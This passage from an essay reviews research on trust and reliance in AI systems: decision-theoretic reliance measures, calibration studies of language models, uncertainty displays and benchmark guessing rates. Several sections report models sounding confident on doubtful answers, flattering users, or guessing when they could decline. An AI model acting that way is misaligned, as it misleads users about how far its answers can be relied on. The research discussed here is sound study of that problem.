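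Everett and colleagues distinguish whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust from whether people treat it as if it could. The evidence suggests that people do treat it that way. In one preprint, participants found it natural to speak of trusting an AI system, but not of trusting the moon or a number. People also apply social rules to machines and see personalities in them. In virtual reality, they adjust their moral judgements to agree with a group of AI avatars, as they do with a group of people.

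None of this shows that people are right to treat AI this way, and Ryan could take it as evidence of how common the mistake is. But it gives researchers a reason to keep studying trust in AI even if the philosophers who reject the concept are correct. Someone who takes a health app's friendly tone for goodwill may tell it things she would never type into a search engine, and her mistake will affect what happens to her.

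### What a user should do differently

If the critics are right, most of the advice in the earlier accounts still applies, though it needs different wording. The user who accepts the app's answers about common conditions but calls a pharmacist about rare ones is weighing the chance of an error against the effort of checking. She makes the same comparison whether she calls the result trust or reliance. She still needs to know how reliable the app is, and she can still rely on it too much or too little.

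However, User B should stop giving her health app the benefit of the doubt. She was fond of it and blamed its errors on her own wording. Ryan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that people can reasonably trust someone with an indifferent record, and that trust often goes beyond the evidence or falls short of it. Going beyond the evidence can make sense, but only towards something that can respond to being trusted. If a manager gives an important job to an employee who has let her down before, he may work harder to deserve her confidence, but a health app doesn't become more accurate because someone has faith in it.

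She should also look for goodwill and obligations in the company. If the app gives her dangerous advice, she can ask who will pay for the harm and who she can complain to. An apology from the app is worth nothing to her. She doesn't necessarily have to trust the company either. Like the women in Potter's example, she can rely on a company to keep her questions private, whatever its motives, if it would lose more from the penalties than it could earn by selling her questions.

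### The hiker at the fork

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol ask what trust in AI is good for, leaving aside whether it is possible. They imagine a hiker in unfamiliar terrain who comes to a fork in the trail. Fog hides both paths and a thunderstorm is approaching. She consults an AI tool trained on hiking data, which recommends the left path because it is shorter. It really is shorter, so she takes it. But the path has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

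The tool was trustworthy about distance, and her trust in it matched. By the usual standard nothing went wrong, even though she injured her head. Whether to trust the tool about the shorter path was only a small part of her problem, because she could also have waited for the fog to clear, climbed to higher ground, turned back or called a more experienced hiker.

Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision. The lowest is the choice itself, such as left or right. The next is the choice of a strategy, such as following a rule, taking small steps, or delegating the decision to someone else. The highest is the question of what the person wants and what her options are. Following an AI system's recommendation is a form of delegating, and trust calibration concerns whether the system is trustworthy enough to be given the decision. Researchers who study only calibration leave out whether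 she should have delegated at all and whether she was asking the right question.

Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small and large worlds. In a small-world problem, a person can list everything that might happen and what might follow from it. She may know the probabilities, as in a lottery, or be able to find them out. In a large-world problem, she can't complete the list, even with more research. Leonard Savage, whose work underlies much of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply his own method to large-world problems. Benk and Sokol think that research on trust began with small-world problems, such as when an operator should rely on an automatic controller, and then spread to medicine, law and finance without anyone checking that its assumptions still held.

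They identify three such assumptions. The first is that there is a known right answer. A surveyor can measure which path is shorter, but nobody can say in advance which path will not lead to a head injury. The second is that the standard for judging the system stays the same. An AI system can change what its user wants, and so change what counts as good advice. Suppose a runner with a painful knee asks the health app how to get fit for a marathon, and after a month of its suggestions about gentle exercise she no longer wants to run one. The advice was poor for her old goal but good for her new one. The third is that the framing is fixed, meaning that the options and aims are settled before the system gives any advice.

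All 1,000 questions in the health app example satisfy these assumptions, because each has an answer that someone can mark as right or wrong, as "Can I take these two medicines together?" does. "Should I have the operation?" doesn't satisfy them, because the answer depends on how the patient feels about pain, risk and time off work, and she may discover some of this only while she is deciding. She can infer very little about how well the app would answer this kind of question from its 95% accuracy on the first kind.

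The hiker is not the best example of a large-world problem, because a mountain rescue service might know how often people fall on each path in wet weather, and she could then in principle find out the probability of an injury. Her trouble is also partly about the contract, since she trusted the tool to find the shorter path when she needed a safe one. Jacovi and colleagues already advise developers to state what their systems can be trusted to do, but that helps only if she knows what she needs, and she hadn't thought about shelter until it rained.

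### Measuring reliance by what it costs

Calibration may need only a better definition. Researchers usually call reliance appropriate if people accept an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition leads to contradictions and propose a measure based on the losses that result from people's mistakes.

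They suppose that a person answers a question alone, then sees the AI system's answer and chooses between the two. Her *reliance level* is how often she chooses the system's answer when it differs from her own. Cases where they agree don't count, because then nobody can tell whose answer she followed. The measure compares four scores:

- The *baseline* (*R*₀) is the score from always following the system or always following the person, whichever is better.
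- The *benchmark* (*R*) is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the question and both answers and always makes the better bet.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* (*R*ₘ) is the best score that a rational decision-maker could get if she had to follow the system as often as the real person did.
- The *behavioural score* (*B*) is what the real person achieved.

Guo and colleagues then divide the person's losses into two parts:

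reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions.

Suppose that the health app's 1,000 questions have yes-or-no answers and that three equally good doctors answer them before seeing what the app says. Each doctor disagrees with the app on 60 common questions and 40 rare ones. In these disagreements, the app is right on 45 of the common questions and 10 of the rare ones, and the doctor is right on the rest. Always following the app would give 55 correct answers and always following the doctor would give 45, so the baseline is the higher score, 55. The best policy is to follow the app on common questions and the doctor on rare ones, which gives 45 + 30 = 75 correct answers. This policy follows the app in 60 of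 the 100 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%.

The first doctor follows the app on every common question, but also on half of the rare ones. The other two can't tell when the app is likely to be right, so they follow it at the same rate on both kinds of question.

| Doctor | Common questions on which she follows the app | Rare questions on which she follows the app | Correct answers (*B*) | *R*ₘ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
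|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 65 | 65 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 53 | 65 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Third | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 51 | 75 | 0 | 1.2 |

The third doctor follows the app exactly as often as she should and gets the worst result. Researchers who recorded only how often people follow advice would rate her reliance as perfect.

The second doctor shows the contradiction in the usual definition. She scores 53, above the 45 she would score alone but below the app's 55, which suggests she should have followed it more. Yet 36 of her 47 errors come from accepting the app's wrong answers, so they suggest she should have followed it less. On Guo and colleagues' measure, she relies on the app too much, but she loses more by following it on the wrong questions.

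Measuring losses in points also shows when a wrong reliance level doesn't matter. If both the person and the system were only guessing, every level from 0% to 100% would give the same poor score, so training the person to rely on the system more or less wouldn't help.

Guo and colleagues used the measure to reanalyse three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The original researchers found that explanations didn't improve results and suspected that they made people rely on the system too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people relied on it too much, but find that this hardly worsened the results. Nearly all the shortfall came from people misjudging which questions to accept the system's advice on. In another experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine.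 The system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants as well, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

The benchmark is hard to estimate in such experiments because almost every question is different. The main method so treats the ideal decision-maker as if she could learn from the data who was right each time, which makes real people look worse than they are. Guo and colleagues call the result an upper bound. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar questions, supported the same conclusions.

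### Where the measure stops working

Benk and Sokol reply that this measure works "because, and only when, the decision problem is already settled". The measure needs a correct answer, a fixed list of options and a fixed rule for scoring them. These requirements correspond closely to the three assumptions they criticise. For the patient deciding about an operation, a researcher couldn't fill in any of the four scores without first deciding what the patient ought to want. Benk and Sokol also object to Hullman and colleagues' suggestion that studies without a framework of this kind should count as mainly descriptive, because they think this would rule out the decisions that matter most.

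Their reply is correct about the limits of the measure, but they offer no measure of their own. They suggest judging a decision by whether the person's picture of the problem reflected her goals and whether she chose a suitable strategy. They admit that this is difficult, and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success. They give no evidence that tools which help people think about their goals lead to better decisions than tools which answer questions accurately.

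The two views can often apply to different parts of the same decision. The decision about an operation contains several small-world questions, such as how often it relieves the pain and how many patients have complications. The patient's trust in the app's answers to these can be too high or too low, and Guo and colleagues' measure would apply to a set of them. Trust can also be well or badly matched at the higher levels. If she asks the app to list her options, she is trusting it not to leave out physiotherapy, and a researcher could check a hundred such lists for missing treatments. She can't use calibration to work out how much pain relief is worth a month off work, and a user who lets the app decide this because it has a good record on facts has overtrusted it.

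### When people would rather have a human

Everett and colleagues point out that even if an AI system could teach children and mark their work as well as human teachers do, and everyone's trust in it matched its ability, it wouldn't follow that schools should use it instead of teachers. They cite scholars who fear "algocracy", in which algorithms increasingly limit what people can take part in, and others who fear that people who hand over moral decisions to AI will lose the skill of making them.

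People object to some uses of AI for reasons other than poor performance. Everett and colleagues report that people are more averse to machines making moral decisions than to them making other kinds of decisions. They also report that people strongly disapprove of autonomous weapons and see them as less moral than soldiers, even though the weapons could be more efficient.

People sometimes prefer a human because they expect an AI system to do worse. A parent may want a teacher to mark her son's essays for this reason, and her objection should weaken if good tests show that the system marks as well as the teacher. Another parent may want someone who knows her son to read what he has written. Better marking wouldn't answer her objection, because she wants more than accurate marks. In terms of contracts, she wants "a teacher reads his essay", which no AI system can fulfil, so she can refuse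 the system without underestimating how well it marks.

Hatherley describes a similar loss in medicine. If AI systems come to diagnose illness better than doctors, doctors will usually have to defer to them for patients to benefit. Patients will then depend less on their doctor's judgement and more on a system that doesn't care about them. Hatherley thinks the trusting relationship between patient and doctor is valuable in itself. It also has practical benefits, because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to their treatment. The practical claim might be false in some cases, since a person may find it easier to tell a machine how much he drinks, but no experiment could settle whether the relationship is valuable in itself.

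Choosing a human over an AI system can also lead to more errors. Suppose an AI system would misdiagnose 20 patients in 1,000 and a doctor would misdiagnose 30. A clinic that uses only the doctor accepts 10 more misdiagnoses for every 1,000 patients. An informed patient may reasonably take that extra risk to deal with a person, just as someone may refuse to ride in a driverless taxi that she believes is safe. The clinic would need a stronger reason to impose the risk on patients who would prefer the AI system, and at night a doctor may not be available.

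Matched trust therefore leaves individuals free to choose a human, but it doesn't settle what an institution should choose for everyone. If a school uses the AI system, some children will lose a teacher their parents wanted to keep. If it doesn't, others may wait weeks for comments they could have had the same evening. The accuracy of the marking matters to that decision, but so do the views of the parents, pupils and teachers it will affect.

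## Do users' beliefs follow how reliable a system is?

Telling people to match their reliance on a system to its reliability helps only if they can judge how reliable it is. The evidence-based account requires users to interpret evidence correctly, and the causal account requires their trust to fall when the system gets worse. Many experiments have tested whether people can judge reliability, but their results are hard to compare because the experiments measure different things.

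### Questionnaires and records of reliance

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. The most common questionnaire dates from 2000 and is about automation in general. It has seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Its developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so many researchers reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all twelve.

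Scharowski and colleagues tested this by having 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate them. A single scale fitted the ratings badly, but separate scales for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. This supports the idea that a person can both trust and distrust a system strongly, although two scales can also appear just because people respond differently to negatively worded statements. In either case, averaging all twelve statements into one score loses information, because someone who strongly agrees with every statement scores near the middle, as does someone with no opinion.

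To find out whether people trust a system at the right times, researchers record whether they follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong. A questionnaire about the system in general can't show this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 studies of this behavior, which use several measures that can give conflicting results.

Suppose the health app and a user answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. Only the app is right on 20, and only the user is right on the other 10. She keeps all her own answers without ever looking at the app's.

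| Measure | What it counts | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the app's | 70 of 100 |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice that matches her final answer | 10 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | Right advice that differs from her final answer | 20 of 80 |
| Relative AI reliance | Right advice she adopts after a wrong first answer | 0 of 20 |
| Relative self-reliance | Wrong advice she rejects after a right first answer | 10 of 10 |

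By the traditional measure of over-reliance, which 13 of the 22 studies use in some form, this user accepted half of the app's wrong advice, although she read none of it. The last two measures count only cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice, so they correctly show that the app had no influence on her. These measures require people to answer once before seeing the advice, as they do in 20 of the studies. But people who have already chosen an answer may think harder about advice that contradicts it, so these studies may understate how readily people accept answers from a chatbot they consult before forming their own.

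A study also needs to measure how people respond to both correct and incorrect advice. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's court rules on AI, describes appropriate reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both matter because a lawyer who rejected everything would catch every error but get no use from the tool.

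### Confidence in single answers

Researchers can also ask how likely someone thinks each answer is to be right. They can then calculate two scores, which measure different abilities.

The *expected calibration error* compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers group answers by the confidence people gave them and calculate:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

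The *area under the curve*, or AUC, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Three users of the health app show how the scores differ. The app still correctly answers 95% of 800 common questions and 50% of 200 rare ones, and ties count as half.

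| User | Confidence, common | Confidence, rare | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall score | 86% | 86% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Knows both rates | 95% | 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Pessimist | 55% | 10% | 40 points | 0.80 |

The pessimist badly underestimates the app but ranks its answers as well as the user who knows both rates. Adding 40 points to each of her estimates would make them match that user's. A warning that lowers everyone's confidence by the same amount can therefore improve calibration without changing discrimination.

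### What people thought three models knew

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both scores to compare people's confidence in language models with the models' own confidence. UC Irvine, where the team works, described the findings as some of the first on how language models communicate uncertainty.

The researchers gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it assigned to each option, which users normally don't see. They then had the model explain its most probable answer. Finally, they showed people the question and the explanation, without the probabilities, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

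GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 each answered 350 exam questions on ten subjects, from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini gave short answers to 336 trivia questions. These had no fixed options, so the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, and each judged 40 questions. In the first experiment, 122 of them saw the models' ordinary explanations.

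| Model | Accuracy on these questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

A model's own probabilities would rank a right answer above a wrong one about three times in four. People would do so about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the model and people the *discrimination gap*. The *calibration gap* is the corresponding difference in calibration error, and it also favoured the model in all three cases. People's calibration error for GPT-3.5 was about 29 percentage points. On the multiple-choice questions, it came mainly from overconfidence.

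People who thought they knew a subject did no better. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' calibration errors were almost identical.

The calibration gap may be larger in this study than in ordinary use. The study used questions spread fairly evenly across the models' levels of confidence, so it included more doubtful cases than a random selection would. A participant who correctly believed that GPT-3.5 usually answers more than 55% of questions correctly would have looked overconfident here. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because it depends only on which answers people rated higher than others. However, participants were not experts, and they received a flat fee of $8 or $5, so careless judgments did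 not reduce their pay.

Newer models have replaced all three, and we can't assume the calibration gap is the same size for them. Someone who expects 90% of answers to be right overestimates a model that scores 55% by 35 points, but is correct about a model that scores 90%. Her calibration improves only because the model did. She may still be just as bad at finding the remaining wrong answers, so repeating the study with current models would be most informative about discrimination, which is how well users tell right answers from wrong ones.

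Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models explain doubtful answers so confidently. Developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, it may continue with the text that best fits that answer, which will usually be an argument for it. The study did not test either explanation.

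### Length, references and flattery

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed the other 179 participants explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. The shortest style gave no reasons and had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

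People were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident with the bare statement. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. People seem to have treated length itself as a sign of quality, much as Liao and Sundar's rules of thumb would predict.

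References can also raise trust in good and bad answers alike among users who don't check them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which users tended to trust answers with references even when the sources were irrelevant or invented. Their trust typically fell once they looked the references up and found them inaccurate, so references can help users who check them find errors.

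Flattery probably raises trust too. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which people rated flattering systems as more intelligent and more moral. People were rating the system as a whole, so the results don't show whether flattery makes errors harder to notice. Researchers could test this by giving people right and wrong answers, each in a flattering and a neutral version, and recording which ones they accept.

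Suppose people accept 70% of a system's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones when its tone is neutral. If flattery raised these figures to 80% and 60%, people would be more trusting, but the 20-point gap would remain. If it raised both to 75%, people would no longer be telling right answers from wrong ones. Ratings of the system's intelligence could rise by the same amount in both cases.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

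People are less confident in a model's answer when it is worded with doubt. In the second experiment, they were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those worded as "sure". This held for all three models.

The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's confidence. To see the effect of wording that reflected this confidence, they kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's probability: "not sure" for low, "somewhat sure" for medium and "sure" for high. Among these ratings, the calibration gap was much smaller than with ordinary explanations, and discrimination was better for every model.

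This is better evidence that the method helps than a general rise or fall in trust would be, because people's confidence moved in different directions for different answers. But it comes from a simulation, and no participant used a system whose expressions of doubt had a consistent meaning. People who did might learn to rely on them more, or might stop noticing them after a few weeks. The method also needs a model with informative internal probabilities, because wording that matches bad probabilities would mislead people.

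Better judgement did not lead to better decisions. Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and they followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. Selecting the honest phrases did not raise their accuracy, because people who rightly doubted an answer usually had no better one. Telling people when to doubt a system is useful mainly if they can get a better answer elsewhere, as the health app's user can by calling a pharmacist.

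### Warnings, highlights and hints

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. Each of the 400 participants, all in the United States, answered two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After a first attempt, they saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the LSAT advice correct half the time.

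A quarter of the participants saw plain advice. For another quarter, it ended with a reminder to verify the information. A third group saw red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group got a hint, meaning an argument for an answer that never named the answer. These are the LSAT results for cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

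| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Hint | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and hints significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced how often people followed right advice, though that drop could be chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio between the two. None of the three alternatives did so on the jar task, where hints made people ignore much more of the advice that would have improved their estimates. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between plain advice and any of the three alternatives on either task.

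The evidence that the reminder worked is weak. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio with the ratio for plain advice 12 times, counting three definitions of reliance for the jars separately. Only the reminder's LSAT result was significant, at *p* = 0.04. If nothing worked and the tests were independent, at least one of the 12 would reach significance 46% of the time. The tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but two LSAT questions are still a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.

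A higher ratio also doesn't always mean better decisions. A person who follows 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2, while one who follows 90% and 50% has a ratio of 1.8. If half of the advice is right, the second person makes the correct choice 70% of the time and the first only 52.5%.

A more useful question is whether people's doubts are accurate enough to act on. Suppose the health app's user calls the pharmacist whenever she doubts an answer, and she doubts right and wrong answers at the same rates as people given plain advice rejected it. Of the 800 common questions, the app gets 40 wrong. She would doubt about 18 of these and about 258 of the 760 right answers. If each call counts as a loss of 10 and each error as a loss of 100, her calls would add 2,760 in losses and prevent 1,760. Her total loss would be 5,000, compared with 4,000 if she never checked. At the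 rates for people who saw the reminder, it would be about 4,190, still worse than never checking.

To gain anything, she would have to doubt wrong answers at least 2.1 times as often as right ones. People with the reminder did so 1.9 times as often, and the others between 1.3 and 1.5 times. These figures only illustrate the problem, because health questions differ from LSAT questions. But when errors are rare, a slight ability to detect them has no practical value, and a user does better to rely on the known error rate for each kind of question.

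On the LSAT questions, participants also gained more confidence after choosing wrongly between their own answer and the advice than after choosing correctly. Among those who followed the advice, only people who saw the reminder gained significantly less confidence from wrong advice than from correct advice.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also finds mixed results elsewhere. Helpful measures included second opinions and *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. Explanations that pointed to similar examples or important features had no clear effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty.

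The level of detail in an uncertainty display may matter as much as having one. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that showed uncertainty for single tokens, for relations within an answer, or for the whole answer. Marking tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. In the LSAT experiment, similar marking made people follow wrong advice less often. The same kind of display can apparently raise or lower trust, and neither experiment showed that it clearly helped people tell good advice from bad.

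Showing uncertainty for relations within an answer had a different drawback. People clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They also said they relied more on the AI and its statements of uncertainty, though they did not agree with the AI more often. A user who relies on the app's statements of uncertainty instead of asking a pharmacist can be misled when the app gives a wrong answer without expressing uncertainty.

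### Telling people about a system's limitations

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning about the weaknesses of an AI system that explains its output helps people judge it more accurately. In the study, 418 people in the United Kingdom evaluated a system that detects melanoma. Each person rated 15 cases. Each case showed an image of a skin lesion, the system's melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a map of the areas that had influenced the system most.

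Before the task, each participant received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, and three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could greatly change the system's output.

Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples made no difference. The introduction with the demonstration changed how people rated single cases, compared with the one that had no examples. It also affected how closely their ratings matched the system's real performance, but only on three of the six performance measures for trust ratings and four of the six for accuracy estimates. A general trust questionnaire showed no reliable effect once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, such as their propensity to trust, so a study that used only the questionnaire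 would have found no reliable effect of disclosure.

Each participant was assigned one of five sets of cases, and the set seemed to matter far more than the introductions. It explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between participants' trust ratings and the system's performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how well the system was doing on the cases they saw.

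A simpler explanation is that people's errors depend on the system's accuracy in each set, even if their ratings don't change. Suppose everyone gives a rating of 70%, whatever they see. If the system is right in 12 of 15 cases in one set (80%) and 8 of 15 in another (53%), ratings are off by 10 points for the first set and 17 for the second. The set then explains all of the variation in people's errors, although nobody noticed a difference. The ratings themselves are better evidence, and the set of cases explained only 6.4% of their variation. People may have responded to the system's performance a little, but much less than the larger figure suggests.

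The study also provides little evidence about whether people learn from experience. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that ratings became more accurate over the 15 cases, but their attempt to model changes in accuracy over time did not give reliable estimates. Participants had little chance to learn, since they saw only 15 cases and weren't shown the correct answers.

Participants barely distinguished between trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 with each other, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Careful definitions in a questionnaire may matter less than researchers hope, at least when people answer three similar questions in a row on the same kind of slider.

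### A week of real earnings

Few experiments give people something of their own to lose. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, came closer by testing a scheduling tool with 51 people who drove or made deliveries for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. The tool used average past earnings in their city to estimate what they would earn each hour, and recommended when to work. Participants used it for seven days and chose whether to follow its recommendations. Following a bad one could cost them part of a day's income.

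The drivers saw estimates in one of four forms: a weekly average, daily averages, a weekly range from pessimistic to optimistic, or the same range with more cautious wording. Before they started work, those who saw the plain range trusted the tool more (4.2 out of 5) than those who saw the weekly average (3.3). The researchers had expected the opposite, because a range makes the possibility of error more visible. Trust was 3.4 among those who saw the range with cautious wording. After a week, trust no longer differed significantly between the four groups.

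Drivers shown daily averages or cautiously worded ranges were more likely to keep using the tool than those shown the weekly average, although they did not trust it more. Only 33 of the 51 drivers finished the week, and the study counted anyone who didn't answer the next day's survey as relying on the tool less. The reliance measure may therefore partly reflect who got tired of surveys.

Drivers trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted, and they were then also more likely to keep relying on it. But earning at least the predicted amount doesn't show that the prediction was accurate. If a driver really makes $25 an hour, a prediction of $26 is nearly right but disappoints her, while a prediction of $15 is badly wrong but pleases her. A company could therefore gain drivers' trust by keeping its estimates low.

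The four groups used the same estimates, so the study shows how presentation and experience change trust, but not whether trust would follow a change in the tool's reliability. Testing that would have required giving some drivers a less reliable tool, as in the protocol Jacovi and colleagues propose. It is easier to justify doing this with mildly inaccurate earnings estimates than with medical advice, especially if the researchers reimburse any losses afterwards.

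### Tests that would settle the question

A convincing experiment would use current models and report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they catch wrong ones. It would also let people check answers with some effort, as they can in life. Researchers could then define success precisely, using the task's error rate, the harm an error does and the effort a check takes to calculate how much more often people must doubt wrong answers than right ones.

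Such experiments are hard to run when errors are rare. If a model gets one answer in 100 wrong, two-thirds of participants who see 40 answers will see no errors. Steyvers et al. and Bo et al. avoided this by using questions or advice with far more errors, but people who expect few errors will then look too trusting. A better experiment could run for longer and tell participants the true error rate, so that it tests only whether they can find the errors. Any errors the researchers plant should be ones the model really makes, since invented ones may be much easier to spot.

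Experiments also need to separate how people respond to a warning from whether the system warns them at the right time. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a design that does this, in which people read messages from an AI worker and judge whether it picked the piece its partner meant. In one version, the researchers use the correct answers to add expressions of doubt to about half of the worker's mistakes. In another, they add them based on the worker's own uncertainty. If only the first version helps, people can use warnings but the system can't yet put them in the right places. If neither helps, better warnings from the system won't solve the problem.

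The stakes should also be larger. Bo and colleagues offered a bonus of at most 26 cents, and Ventura and colleagues gave the top tenth of their participants £1.50. Lawyers would be a good group to study because they already use AI at work and courts may punish them for citing invented cases. Williams reports that existing research on legal AI measures how often some tools fail but not how likely people are to catch the failures.

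Legal work also includes errors that a reader can't see in the draft. A lawyer can look up an invented case in a database, but she would have to redo the research to find out that a draft omits the decision that controls the outcome. Experiments in which people mark answers as right or wrong don't cover such omissions.

Agents that act for days would combine these difficulties. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a week while managing someone's email and bookings, and 10 of them are mistakes. A user who reviews 20 actions at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding no mistakes. The mistakes may also be omissions, and their effects may appear only after the week is over. A useful trial would give people agents of differing reliability for several weeks of their own work, secretly make some agents better or worse halfway through, and record what people delegate, what they inspect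 and which mistakes they find before those mistakes cause harm.

It would be reasonable to let users judge agents for themselves if they delegated less to the worse ones and cut back within days when an agent became less reliable. If users treated good and bad agents alike, even with money at stake and time to check, they would need error rates from someone who had measured them.

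## Are the cues that users receive truthful?

People who can't spot a system's errors themselves need other cues to judge how often it makes them. The system's answers may show when it is unsure. Its maker publishes figures, outside firms test it, and other bodies issue labels or write laws about what users must be told. Any of these cues can be false, or true but irrelevant to what the user needs to know, and some of the people who supply them earn more when users believe them.

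### Guessing and declining

When the health app declines a question, its user knows to call the pharmacist, but a wrong guess looks to her like any other answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models guess when they should decline to answer. It tests factual recall in six fields, including health and law. The firm reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October was 4%.

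Neither figure is the share of all answers that are wrong. The firm sorts a model's responses into correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted, and then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

guessing rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The guessing rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of Fable's responses must be incorrect and about 9% partial or not attempted. Its guessing rate is therefore around 57% (12 ÷ 21), although only about one in eight of its responses is wrong.

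A model with a low guessing rate can even give more wrong answers than one with a high rate. Here are two invented models that each face 1,000 questions:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Guessing rate | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, often guesses | 960 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 2.4% |
| Poorly informed, seldom guesses | 300 | 28 | 672 | 4% | 8.5% |

Real rankings contain hints of this. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards (about 1.7 billion parameters, judging by its name), has one of the three lowest guessing rates on the test, at 8%. It probably achieved this by declining many questions.

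The rate still matters a lot to someone who can get help elsewhere. Suppose two versions of the health app both answer 100 of the 200 rare questions correctly. On the remaining 100, one version guesses 59% of the time and the other 4%, and both decline the rest. As before, the user loses 100 from an error and 10 from a call to the pharmacist. She calls about every question the app declines and accepts every answer it gives.

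| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 59 | 4 |
| Questions declined | 41 | 96 |
| Chance that an answer is right | 63% | 96% |
| Her total loss | 6,310 | 1,360 |

Checking all 200 questions would cost her 2,000. She should do that with the first version, but with the second she can accept any answer it gives, even about rare conditions, because its answering at all is good evidence that the answer is correct.

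It is less certain that Artificial Analysis' figures apply to her own app. The rate depends on settings that she can't see. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 4% of such questions at medium effort, but in October Artificial Analysis put its rate at high effort at 11%. The company behind her app may also let the model search the web, which would change what it gets right, or tell it to always give an answer. The health scores would still be a better guide for her than the overall figure.

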